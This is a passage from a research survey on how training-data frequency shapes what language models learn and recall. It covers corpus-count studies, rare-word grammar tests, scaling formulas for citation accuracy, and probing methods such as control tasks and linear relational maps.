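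The researchers' search for the construction may have missed a few examples. To test whether this could explain the result, they replaced 300 of the known examples with an ungrammatical word order, as if those were the ones a search had missed. This barely changed the models' scores. They also trained models on a corpus in which every example had the order "five beautiful a days". These models passed 37 percent of the tests of that order, although it appeared more than 2,000 times in their training data. They passed about 43 percent of the tests of the real construction, which was absent from that data.

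To find out what the models were learning from, Misra and Mahowald also removed more common patterns, each time replacing them with the same amount of other text from the corpus. Scores fell sharply when they removed phrases such as "a few days", either alone or together with sentences such as "five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural measurement as a single thing. The corpus contains 62,744 utterances of these two kinds. Adjectives normally follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and scores also fell sharply when enough text was removed to make the two equally common there. Removing the same amount of text at random lowered scores less.

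Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" are among the most similar-looking patterns, with the same word order after the article, but removing them from the training data had almost no effect. The models seem to have needed evidence that English can treat several things as one unit.

Removing related patterns mattered much less when the construction itself stayed in the corpus. Variety also helped, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples into two equal sets, one with more varied adjectives and nouns in the slots, and trained models on one set or the other. Models trained on the more varied set scored higher on new phrases.

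The experiment covers only one construction, and it tests whether models prefer the right form, not whether they understand it. But it shows that an exposure count can greatly understate the evidence available to a model. The count for "a beautiful five days" was zero, yet tens of thousands of other phrases helped the models accept it. An arbitrary fact, such as Maren Oskvig's birthplace, has no related phrases that would help a model learn it in this way.

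### Familiar rules with rare words

Testing models on rare words is another way to separate general rules from knowledge of particular items. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt BLiMP, an older grammar test, with words of different frequencies. Each test question pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The new version has 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs each for common, rare and very rare words. The very rare words occur between once in 6 million and once in 60 million words of ordinary English.

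Seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families assigned much lower probability to sentences with rarer words, but their preference for the grammatical sentence hardly changed. Their average accuracy was 77.5 percent with common words and 76 percent with very rare ones. In the very rare set, 86 percent of the related word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred together in a large reference corpus of American English, so the models can't have relied much on having seen the words together.

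The average drop was small, but some drops were much larger. Accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell by 14 points. Recognizing that "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't requires knowing that "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" doesn't. Accuracy also fell where the answer depended on whether a rare noun refers to a man or a woman. Where a word's ending marked the contrast, as in subject-verb agreement, accuracy held steady or rose, perhaps because common words have misleading associations.

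The size of the drop also depends on how researchers test the models. For sentences that leave out a verb's object, accuracy fell by less than 2 points when White and Arase compared probabilities, but by 14 points when they asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable. On common words, the models scored much higher when asked directly than when probabilities were compared, so the probability comparison had missed knowledge about common words that did not fully extend to rarer ones.

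People find some of these sentences difficult too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, mostly from types on which the models had got worse. For those types, the share of pairs the speakers couldn't decide rose from about 16 percent with common words to 33 percent with very rare ones. Keeping only the pairs that at least two of the three got right reduced the models' drop from 6.7 points to 4.2. The word frequencies also come from outside estimates of English usage, so a word counted as rare may have been common in a particular model's training data.

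### Distinctions that speakers don't make

Grammar tests usually check whether a model draws a distinction that linguists already draw. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) asked whether the same methods would also confirm distinctions that don't exist. They collected 100 sentences for each of five basic clause types, such as passives, and checked that speakers would see all 100 sentences of each type as the same construction.

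They then invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction". They gave GPT-4 one sentence as an example of it and asked which three of six others were also examples. All six had the same structure, so there was no right answer. GPT-4 nearly always picked three anyway, and its choices agreed with one another 90 to 95 percent of the time, whatever the name or example. High agreement was easier to reach because, with 100 sentences and 100 prompts for each name, few pairs of sentences would have come up together more than once.

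Dunn and Eida averaged Pythia-1.4B's hidden states for each sentence and used a program to divide the sentences of each clause type into two groups. A probe could tell the groups apart with a score of at least 0.93 out of 1, higher than most of its scores for distinguishing real constructions. Dunn and Eida found no grammatical difference between the groups and concluded that the models had learned constructions that people don't have.

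The evidence for this is weak, because the grouping program assigned each sentence to the nearer of two central points. A flat boundary always separates groups formed this way, and the probe only had to find it. Their warning about method is more convincing. A linguist who had proposed either false distinction in advance would have taken these scores as confirmation. Misra and Mahowald's experiment is less open to this objection, because it changed the training data and included ungrammatical constructions for comparison.

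### A model trained only on elementary-school text

When a model answers a question correctly after further training or after seeing worked examples, it may have gained a new ability, or these may have brought out one it already had. This is hard to settle for most models because their original training covered nearly everything. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 88 billion tokens of web text, filtered to keep only material suitable for American pupils up to fifth grade (about age 10 or 11). They trained a second model in the same way on unfiltered text.

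LittleLearner explains gravity as "the force that pulls everything down" and Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". It answered elementary-school science questions well but did far worse on more advanced ones, while the unfiltered model did about equally well on both. Li and colleagues searched LittleLearner's training text for 126 phrases from more advanced lessons and found them in 0.09 percent of passages, so the filter had let through a very small amount of advanced material.

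They then tried three ways of improving the model's mathematics. Increasing its size from 0.6 billion to 5 billion parameters helped with elementary-school problems and somewhat with sixth- and seventh-grade ones, which use much of the same arithmetic. It made almost no difference in eighth grade. Adding three worked solutions to the prompt helped a little with elementary-school problems and not at all with later ones. Written explanations had no effect.

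Li and colleagues trained LittleLearner further, first on elementary-school examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. LittleLearner improved clearly on elementary-school problems but only slightly on harder ones, whether the reinforcement learning used elementary-school problems or problems from all grades. The same training on all grades improved the unfiltered model much more on the harder problems, presumably because that model already had more of the relevant knowledge. This kind of reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces, so it can do little when the model almost never solves a problem.

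These results suggest that prompting and later training mostly draw out abilities a model already has, at least for mathematics in a model of this size. They don't rule out that later training can add something new. Slocum and colleagues added detailed false claims to finished models by training them on thousands of documents. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a similar amount of text could teach LittleLearner eighth-grade mathematics, and they note that learning from examples in the prompt may work better in much larger models.

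## Counting facts in training corpora and comparing them with answers

Li and colleagues knew roughly what LittleLearner's training text contained because they had filtered it themselves. For a model trained on ordinary web text, researchers instead search the corpus for a fact, count how often it occurs, and then ask the model about it. This requires a public corpus, so it works for open models such as BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo but not for GPT-5. But the method can be used to study real facts in the wordings people used, and models far larger than most researchers could train for an experiment.

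### From a question to a count

Most later studies follow the approach of Kandpal, Deng and colleagues in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, on 2.1 terabytes of training text to record which documents mention which entities. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they chose the most common entity among the accepted answers and the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it. The question's count was the number of documents mentioning both.

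They then asked the models the questions without giving them any documents to consult. Each prompt contained four solved examples and the question, and they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. They then grouped the questions by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and calculated each group's accuracy.

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55 percent of those that had about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

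Counting documents that mention just one of a question's two entities predicts accuracy less well. Those counts also correlate with accuracy overall, but the correlation disappears among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. Single-entity counts seem to predict accuracy only because famous names tend to appear together.

Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with a count of zero because they assumed the entity linker had failed. Their curves therefore can't show how often a model answers correctly when no document mentions both entities.

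Later studies made the counting easier or stricter. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used WIMBD, a tool that indexes whole training corpora and counts the documents that contain given words. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues) counted only sentences that contain both names, and accepted aliases such as "Boeing" for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes".

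### Removing the documents and training again

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether models do worse on rare questions because those questions are harder. They found that people answering Natural Questions were most accurate on the questions with the fewest training documents. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result shows that rare questions aren't harder to understand, but the answers could still be harder to remember.

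For a stronger check, Kandpal and colleagues changed the training data. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte web corpus. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group, deleted every document their method had matched to any of these questions, about 30 percent of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

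This is good evidence that the documents cause much of the success on common questions. It doesn't show how much each document contributes, because Kandpal and colleagues removed all of them at once. Keeping a tenth or a half of them would have shown how accuracy changes with the number of documents. The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at the affected questions, but this doesn't separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of shorter training. Training a third model on C4 with a random 30 percent missing would have separated them.

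### Page views and exact copies

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page instead of searching the corpus. They generated 14,000 questions from Wikidata, covering 16 kinds of relation. Page views are easy to look up and depend only on the question, so software can use them to decide whether to retrieve a document before a model answers. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph did better than GPT-3 without retrieval. On questions about popular subjects, retrieved text sometimes misled the larger models.

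*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a system that retrieves documents from a model's own training data. Retrieval greatly reduced the models' difficulty with questions that few training documents cover. For those questions, the training data contained useful information that the models couldn't supply without retrieval.

Exact copies are easier to count than facts, because a program can check whether two passages match without judging what they mean. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that verbatim memorization rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies in the training data, and the number of tokens of context in the prompt. Each doubling of the number of copies therefore adds about the same amount of memorization. Because longer prompts draw out more memorized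 text, a model may have stored a passage that it can't continue from a short prompt. The pattern was less regular across model families.

*Beyond Scaling* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that PaLM, an older Google model, correctly completed over 40 percent of passages repeated more than 500 times in its training data. These results concern reciting a text, not answering questions about it.

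### Where size helps

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models do better on rare facts. In Mallen and colleagues' test, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15 and 16 percent of the 4,000 least popular questions right, and a much larger version of GPT-3 got 19 percent. Size helped mostly on questions about popular subjects.

Christoph and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They trained eight models, in four designs and two sizes, on the same 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The models had between 172 million and 432 million parameters. For each fact, they compared the probabilities a model gave to several complete statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and took the most probable one as the model's answer.

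On facts found in fewer than 1,024 sentences, accuracy ranged from 26 to 33 percent, and the larger model of each design beat the smaller by 2 to 4 points. On more frequent facts, accuracy ranged from 79 to 89 percent, and the smaller model did better in two of the four designs. Christoph and colleagues conclude that models differ mainly on rare facts. The spread in percentage points was wider on frequent facts, but the larger model of each design was consistently better only on rare ones.

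Both results could come from one S-shaped curve. Mallen and colleagues' least popular questions would lie near its flat bottom, where making the model larger doesn't yet help much. Christoph and colleagues' frequent facts would lie near its flat top, where there is little room left to improve.

### A formula for size and topic frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted such a curve. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference. The quality score, from 0 to 1, combined the accuracy of these details with relevance to the topic. For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the best fit was

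quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here S is the number of published works on the topic, and P is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, since the fitted values make sense only in that unit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For climate change, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For rural school dropout, it gives 0.04 and 0.35 for the same two sizes. In this formula, a tenfold increase in parameters raises quality as much as a roughly 1,650-fold increase in published works.

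The reasoning behind the formula is that a network has to store more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and recalling one picks up noise from the others. The model recalls a concept once its signal exceeds the noise. Frequent exposure strengthens the signal, and a larger network has less noise. Smith and colleagues treat this as a motivation for the formula and accept that their data don't rule out other forms.

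They describe three regimes:

- On the *floor*, models fill in templates. Llama 3.2 1B listed nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. In Qwen3 8B's references, "Smith" appeared as a first author on all 24 topics.
- On the *ramp*, quality rises with both size and topic frequency. The service fully verified 30 percent of references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 63 percent at 70 billion and 72 percent at 405 billion. Many others described a real paper with some details wrong.
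- Near the *ceiling*, gains level off. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.847, so the highest scores may not be a true limit.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, a rarer topic. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, although their printed formula gives about 33 trillion. These two topics exaggerate how closely DeepSeek V4 Pro's quality tracked topic frequency, since the two were almost uncorrelated across all 24 topics.

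The formula explains 59.9 percent of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size alone accounts for 42.1 percent, and topic frequency adds 17.8 percentage points. Models of the same size differed in quality by up to 0.23, so some of the remaining 40 percent comes from differences in training.

S is a weak stand-in for exposure because it counts published works rather than occurrences in training text. It also reflects how many papers a model can choose from. A model asked about climate change can list ten of the most famous papers among more than a million, but rural school dropout has only a few dozen. Comparing citation counts is less affected by this problem, because the comparison covers the real papers each model recalled on the same topics. Correct references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter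 base model. Larger models apparently recall papers that other texts mention less often.

One of the researchers co-founded the checking service. The other four validated it without using his ratings. The service's ratings matched those of human reviewers in 94.4 percent of cases, and it never classified a fabricated reference as real.

### When the names also appear apart

A count of shared documents ignores how often two names appear without each other. Jiang and colleagues combine both kinds of information in a predictor based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Its core is

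I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

where P(s) is the share of documents that mention the subject, P(o) the share that mention the object, and P(s, o) the share that mention both. The fraction compares the number of shared documents with the number expected by chance.

Suppose a corpus of 1 million documents mentions Tartu in 10,000 and mentions two engineers together with Tartu in 100 each. If the first engineer appears in 120 documents, she would appear with Tartu in about one by chance, so 100 is far more than expected. If the second appears in 5,000, the number expected by chance is 50. The two facts have the same co-occurrence count, but I is more than six times as high for the first. To get the final score, Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of I, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and raise it to a power that depends slightly on the model's size.

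They tested the score on 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, using 12,671 facts and 20 wordings of each question. These cases show where co-occurrence misleads:

| Fact | Texts mentioning the subject | Texts mentioning both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | 398 | 172 | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of Estonia | 307 | 160 | 57.0% |
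| The capital of Ohio is Columbus | 11,894,303 | 1,210,957 | 19.3% |
| Paris is located in Europe | 20,902,571 | 3,761,610 | 4.3% |

The last case isn't really a failure of knowledge. As Jiang and colleagues point out, a model asked where Paris is will probably say France, which the test marks wrong. A model could also guess Budapest from a Hungarian name. Even so, the new score predicts accuracy much better than co-occurrence does. For Pythia-12B, it explained 86 percent of the variation in accuracy between groups of facts, compared with 60 percent for co-occurrence. For the 20 percent of facts with the fewest shared documents, it explained 76 percent, compared with 5 percent for co-occurrence.

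Almost all the improvement comes from accounting for how often the names appear apart. Adding model size raised the share of variation explained by less than half a percentage point. This isn't surprising, because Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model, and size doesn't vary within a model.

They also infer that there is a limit to how much training alone can store, because accuracy stayed at about 53 to 63 percent in four large models even for facts with the highest scores. The test itself may explain this limit. Some of the 20 wordings are odd, such as "[name]'s cradle was in", and accuracy on birthplaces varied from 19 to 28 percent depending on the wording.

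### Good predictions for groups, poor ones for single facts

Most of the impressive figures in this research describe averages. Liu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 means a perfect straight line. It was already 0.95 after 125 billion of the model's 1.7 trillion training tokens.

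They then tried to predict whether the model would recall each fact. For each language, they chose the count threshold that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. The predictions were right for 60 percent of facts in Spanish, the lowest share, and 84 percent in Greek, the highest. In English they were right for 82 percent, but the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so always predicting recall would have been almost as accurate.

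A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose there are five equally large groups of facts, each ten times as frequent as the one before, and a model's accuracies on them are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency. But someone who knows only which group a fact belongs to can correctly predict whether the model will get it right just 62 percent of the time. Frequency explains all the variation between the group averages but only 8 percent of the variation between single answers.

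Real data show a similar gap. In Mallen and colleagues' test, the correlation between popularity and correctness on a single question ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to 0.4 for GPT-3, so popularity accounted for about 1 to 16 percent of the variation in correctness. Some of the remaining variation is unavoidable, because each answer is either right or wrong even when the model's probability of answering correctly is between 0 and 1.

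Jiang and colleagues reduced that problem by averaging 400 answers to each question. Even so, when they used co-occurrence to predict Pythia-12B's accuracy on each fact, the root-mean-square error was about 30 percentage points. Their own score reduced this only to about 27. How often two names occur together and apart therefore leaves most of the differences in accuracy between facts unexplained. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise describe failures on rare knowledge as poorly characterized.

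### Right answers without exposure

Some of the unexplained correct answers come from guessing. In Mallen and colleagues' test, accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high and had no clear relation to popularity, probably because models can guess the country from the subject's name. When asked for a colour, models often defaulted to "red". Answers to questions about authors, directors and occupations are harder to guess, and the larger models' accuracy on these tended to follow popularity more closely.

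Similarly, in Jiang and colleagues' results, Pythia-14M, a tiny model, answered 598 of the facts correctly at least 80 percent of the time, while Pythia-12B answered 745 that reliably. If these were mostly the same facts, most of the facts the large model answered reliably could be answered with hardly any stored knowledge. The grading may have contributed, because an answer passed if the expected name appeared anywhere in it. If a product was named after its maker, a model could pass by repeating the question.

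Liu and colleagues attribute many of the rare facts that OLMo recalled in other languages to transfer from English. As evidence, they report that the model's hidden states for a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong. But these facts were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a guess is also most likely to be right. Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer between English and Arabic for invented facts. The counts are also ambiguous for languages that share an alphabet. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a search for the French fact returns documents in both languages.

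### Why real text makes learning look slow

Gaber and colleagues' 360-million-parameter models correctly answered 96 percent of questions about invented facts after 1,000 exposures to each fact. BLOOM-176B, which is almost 500 times as large, correctly answered little more than half of the TriviaQA questions that had 10,000 relevant documents in its training data.

Part of the difference is that most of these documents don't state the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, only 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 percent contained something relevant. At that rate, about 3,300 of 10,000 documents would contain the answer. Many of those may be reprints, from which a model can learn much less than from varied statements, and some will state the fact in the opposite order from the one the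 question requires.

Counting errors can also flatten the curve. Suppose a model learns every fact after exactly 300 statements of it. The model will learn a fact at a count of 300 if every counted document states it, but at a count of 30,000 if only one in 100 does. Across many facts that vary in this way, average accuracy rises slowly between those two counts, even though the model learns each fact in a single step. Competition from other text could have the same effect if it raises the threshold for some facts more than for others.

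The tests differ too. Gaber and colleagues' models chose from four options, while BLOOM had to produce an answer that matched exactly. Christoph and colleagues also offered options, but they counted sentences instead of documents. Their models were about the same size as Gaber and colleagues' and scored 79 to 89 percent on facts found in at least 1,024 sentences. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what researchers count and how they pose the questions.

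But some of it remains. Christoph and colleagues fitted this curve, where x is the number of sentences:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

For their best model, α was 0.12. The curve predicts 12 percent accuracy when the count is zero, which must reflect guesses or statements that the search missed. It predicts about 49 percent at 100 sentences and 62 percent at 1,000. Halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many sentences. The curve is probably too flat for common facts, because it reaches only 78 percent at 100,000 sentences, while the model averaged 85 percent on all facts with counts above 1,024.

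Other confounds make the effect of frequency look larger than it is. Popular facts tend to come with familiar wording, which may help a model regardless of how often the fact appeared in training. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) found that models mostly did better on test items that shared more words with their training data, and did worse when the words changed but the meaning stayed the same. Popular people also have more related facts written about them, which can help a model guess.

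These confounds make the curve steeper, while counting errors make it flatter, and nobody has measured how far the two cancel out. Researchers could find out by adding invented facts to a web corpus, in a realistic mixture of direct statements, passing mentions and reprints, and then running the usual search for them. They would know the true number of statements, so they could measure the search's error and its effect on the curve.

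## Reading representations with probes and other tools

Researchers examine a model's hidden states to learn what it encodes, because corpus counts only describe its training data and its answers only show its output. A probe can recover a great deal from these states, including information the model hasn't stored or doesn't use. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model stores or uses the information until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations.

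### Where to look and what to compare it with

Suppose researchers want to test whether a model has stored the birthplace of Maren Oskvig, the invented engineer. If they input "Maren Oskvig was born in Tartu and designed bridges" and probe the hidden state at "bridges", the probe may find Tartu only because the sentence contains it. Ending the input at her name avoids this problem. The probe's position can change the result completely, as it did when Allen-Zhu and Li probed for employers at different points in a biography.

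The researchers also have to choose a layer. Early layers may not have retrieved the birthplace yet, and the last layers may mostly hold information about the next word. If the researchers try all 32 layers of a model and report the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. They can avoid this by training the probe on one group of people, choosing the layer with a second group, and reporting the accuracy on a third. Oskvig has to be in the third group, because a probe trained on her hidden state could learn to output Tartu for it.

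They then need a baseline from the input text alone because, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, the complete input to a deterministic model already constrains its hidden states. The researchers could train a classifier to predict birthplaces from the spelling of people's names. If it gets 40 percent right and the probe gets 60 percent, the probe does 20 points better than the baseline. Even those 20 points may not come from stored birthplaces, because the model trained on far more text than the classifier and may have learned better rules about which surnames go with which towns. To check, the researchers could test the probe on people who never appear in the model's training data. If it still got 60 percent right, rules about names would explain the whole result.

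### Control tasks

A probe also learns from its own training examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe can succeed at this *control task* only by identifying each word and memorizing its label.

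*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 units beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real labels, but by more than 21 points on the random ones. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real labels is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes, because a probe that can memorize so much depends less on grammatical information in the hidden states.

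The same test works for birthplaces. Researchers could assign each surname a random town, shared by everyone with that surname. Suppose a linear probe gets 60 percent of the real towns and 15 percent of the random ones, while a larger probe gets 62 and 50 percent. Their selectivities are 45 and 12 points, so the linear probe's result is more informative despite its lower accuracy. The spelling baseline is still needed, because real surnames are associated with particular regions and random labels destroy that association. A probe could therefore be highly selective while recovering only the regional origin of a name.

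Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). On a network with an untrained layer in place of ELMo's trained ones, the probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6 points. By accuracy alone, the second layer is barely better than a network that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and the untrained network rely more on the identity of each word, which is harder to recover from the second layer.

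Later work has questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives "love" a single label, although the word can be a noun or a verb. It argues that the best strategy is therefore memorization and that the task bears little resemblance to natural language. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74 percent of the random labels right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't contain information that helps with a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how briefly the labels can be written down given the hidden states. This measure requires less adjustment of the probe's settings.

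Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a standard check, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to current models. The probes in that study predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Hidden states from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among hidden states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

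### Removing information to see whether a model uses it

Even a probe that passes all these checks doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode sentence properties they don't need for their task. Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing the hidden state.

One method is *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and others introduced in 2021. A linear probe for a property multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers subtract the part of every hidden state that lies along this direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe can recover the property. They let the model continue from the altered states. Since removing any information may do some damage, they also remove the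 same number of random directions for comparison. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts that the 2021 study concluded that how well a probe recovers a property doesn't correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task.

Removal can mislead whether or not the output changes. If the output stays the same, the model may have kept a copy of the information at another position, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If the output changes, the removed directions may have carried something else as well.

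Replacing the information is a more specific test. If researchers change the model's hidden state for Oskvig so that it points to Pärnu instead of Tartu, and the model then outputs Pärnu as her birthplace, general damage is unlikely to explain the new answer.

### Linear maps and co-occurrence counts

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used replacements of this kind to test whether models' hidden states represent a relation more simply when its subjects and objects appear together more often in the training data.

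Take the input "Miles Davis plays the", which a model continues with "trumpet". Call the hidden state at the end of the name, in one of the middle layers, s. The model's remaining layers turn s into o, the last-layer hidden state from which it predicts the next token. Merullo and colleagues write this computation as F(s) and, following earlier work by Hernandez and others, approximate it with

F(s) ≈ Ws + b

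W is a grid of numbers that converts one vector into another, and b is a fixed vector. The same W and b have to work for every musician, even though they replace a computation far more complicated than a linear formula.

To find W, the researchers take eight examples of the relation and calculate how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. W is the average of these slopes, and b is the average of F(s) − Ws. For example, if s and o were single numbers, and F(2) were 5 with a slope of 3 there, then W would be 3, b would be 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, and the formula would predict 3 × 2.5 − 1 = 6.5 for s = 2.5. If F bends sharply between 2 and 2.5, the prediction will be wrong. In practice, the slopes come out too small, so Merullo and colleagues multiply W by a constant that they choose for each relation.

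They judge the result by two scores. *Faithfulness* is how often the formula leads to the same next token as the full model, even if that token is wrong. *Causality* is how often an edit based on W changes the answer as intended. For example, to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, they work backwards through W to find the change in s that should move o from "trumpet" to "guitar", add it to his hidden state and run the model. They mostly rely on causality, because a model that gives the same answer to nearly everything, as early copies often do, can get a high faithfulness score.

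They started with 25 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals or people and their mothers, with 10,488 different subjects and objects in total. They left out the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74 percent of the answers were Antarctica. For OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, they searched about 2 trillion training tokens and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They could therefore tell how often each pair had appeared in training before each of eight saved copies was made. For GPT-J, they could only count the documents in the whole corpus that contained both the subject and the object.

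Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences per pair (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) appeared. It averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that had passed the threshold after only 41 billion training tokens usually had high scores already, so the number of co-occurrences seems to matter more than how long the model has trained.

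Causality also closely tracked the model's accuracy when it was given a few solved examples before each question. In the final model, the two differed by 11 percentage points on average. The main exceptions were infrequent relations. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but the causality score was only 44 percent. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. The model evidently encoded most of these facts without a single linear map that worked for all of them.

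### Working back from a model to its training data

If frequency affects a model's hidden states, someone with access to those states might be able to estimate the frequency without seeing the training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to do this from faithfulness, causality and the model's probability of giving the right answer. They tested it on held-out relations and counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number.

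About 70 percent of the program's estimates of how often an object appeared were correct. Without the faithfulness and causality scores, the program did hardly better than guessing the average. Its estimates for pairs were only slightly better than always guessing the average, even though pair counts correlated more strongly with causality. Pair counts lie close together, which makes it hard to improve on guessing the average.

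When they fitted the program to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, it got 65 percent of the object counts right, compared with 42 percent from probabilities and accuracy alone. In the other direction, it got 49 percent, compared with 41 percent, and the margins of error overlap. Some individual estimates were also very poor. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the program estimated 5,826 from the question about Prince William's mother and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry. *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, reasonably described the signal as "weak but significant".

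### What the thresholds don't establish

Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data, so they do not claim that co-occurrence causes linear representations. Many of the frequent relations concern countries, and the many other facts written about countries could also matter. The saved copies let researchers follow one relation as its count rises, but they still cover the same 24 relations. A stronger test would be to invent several relations of the same kind and train a model on text that states each one a different number of times.

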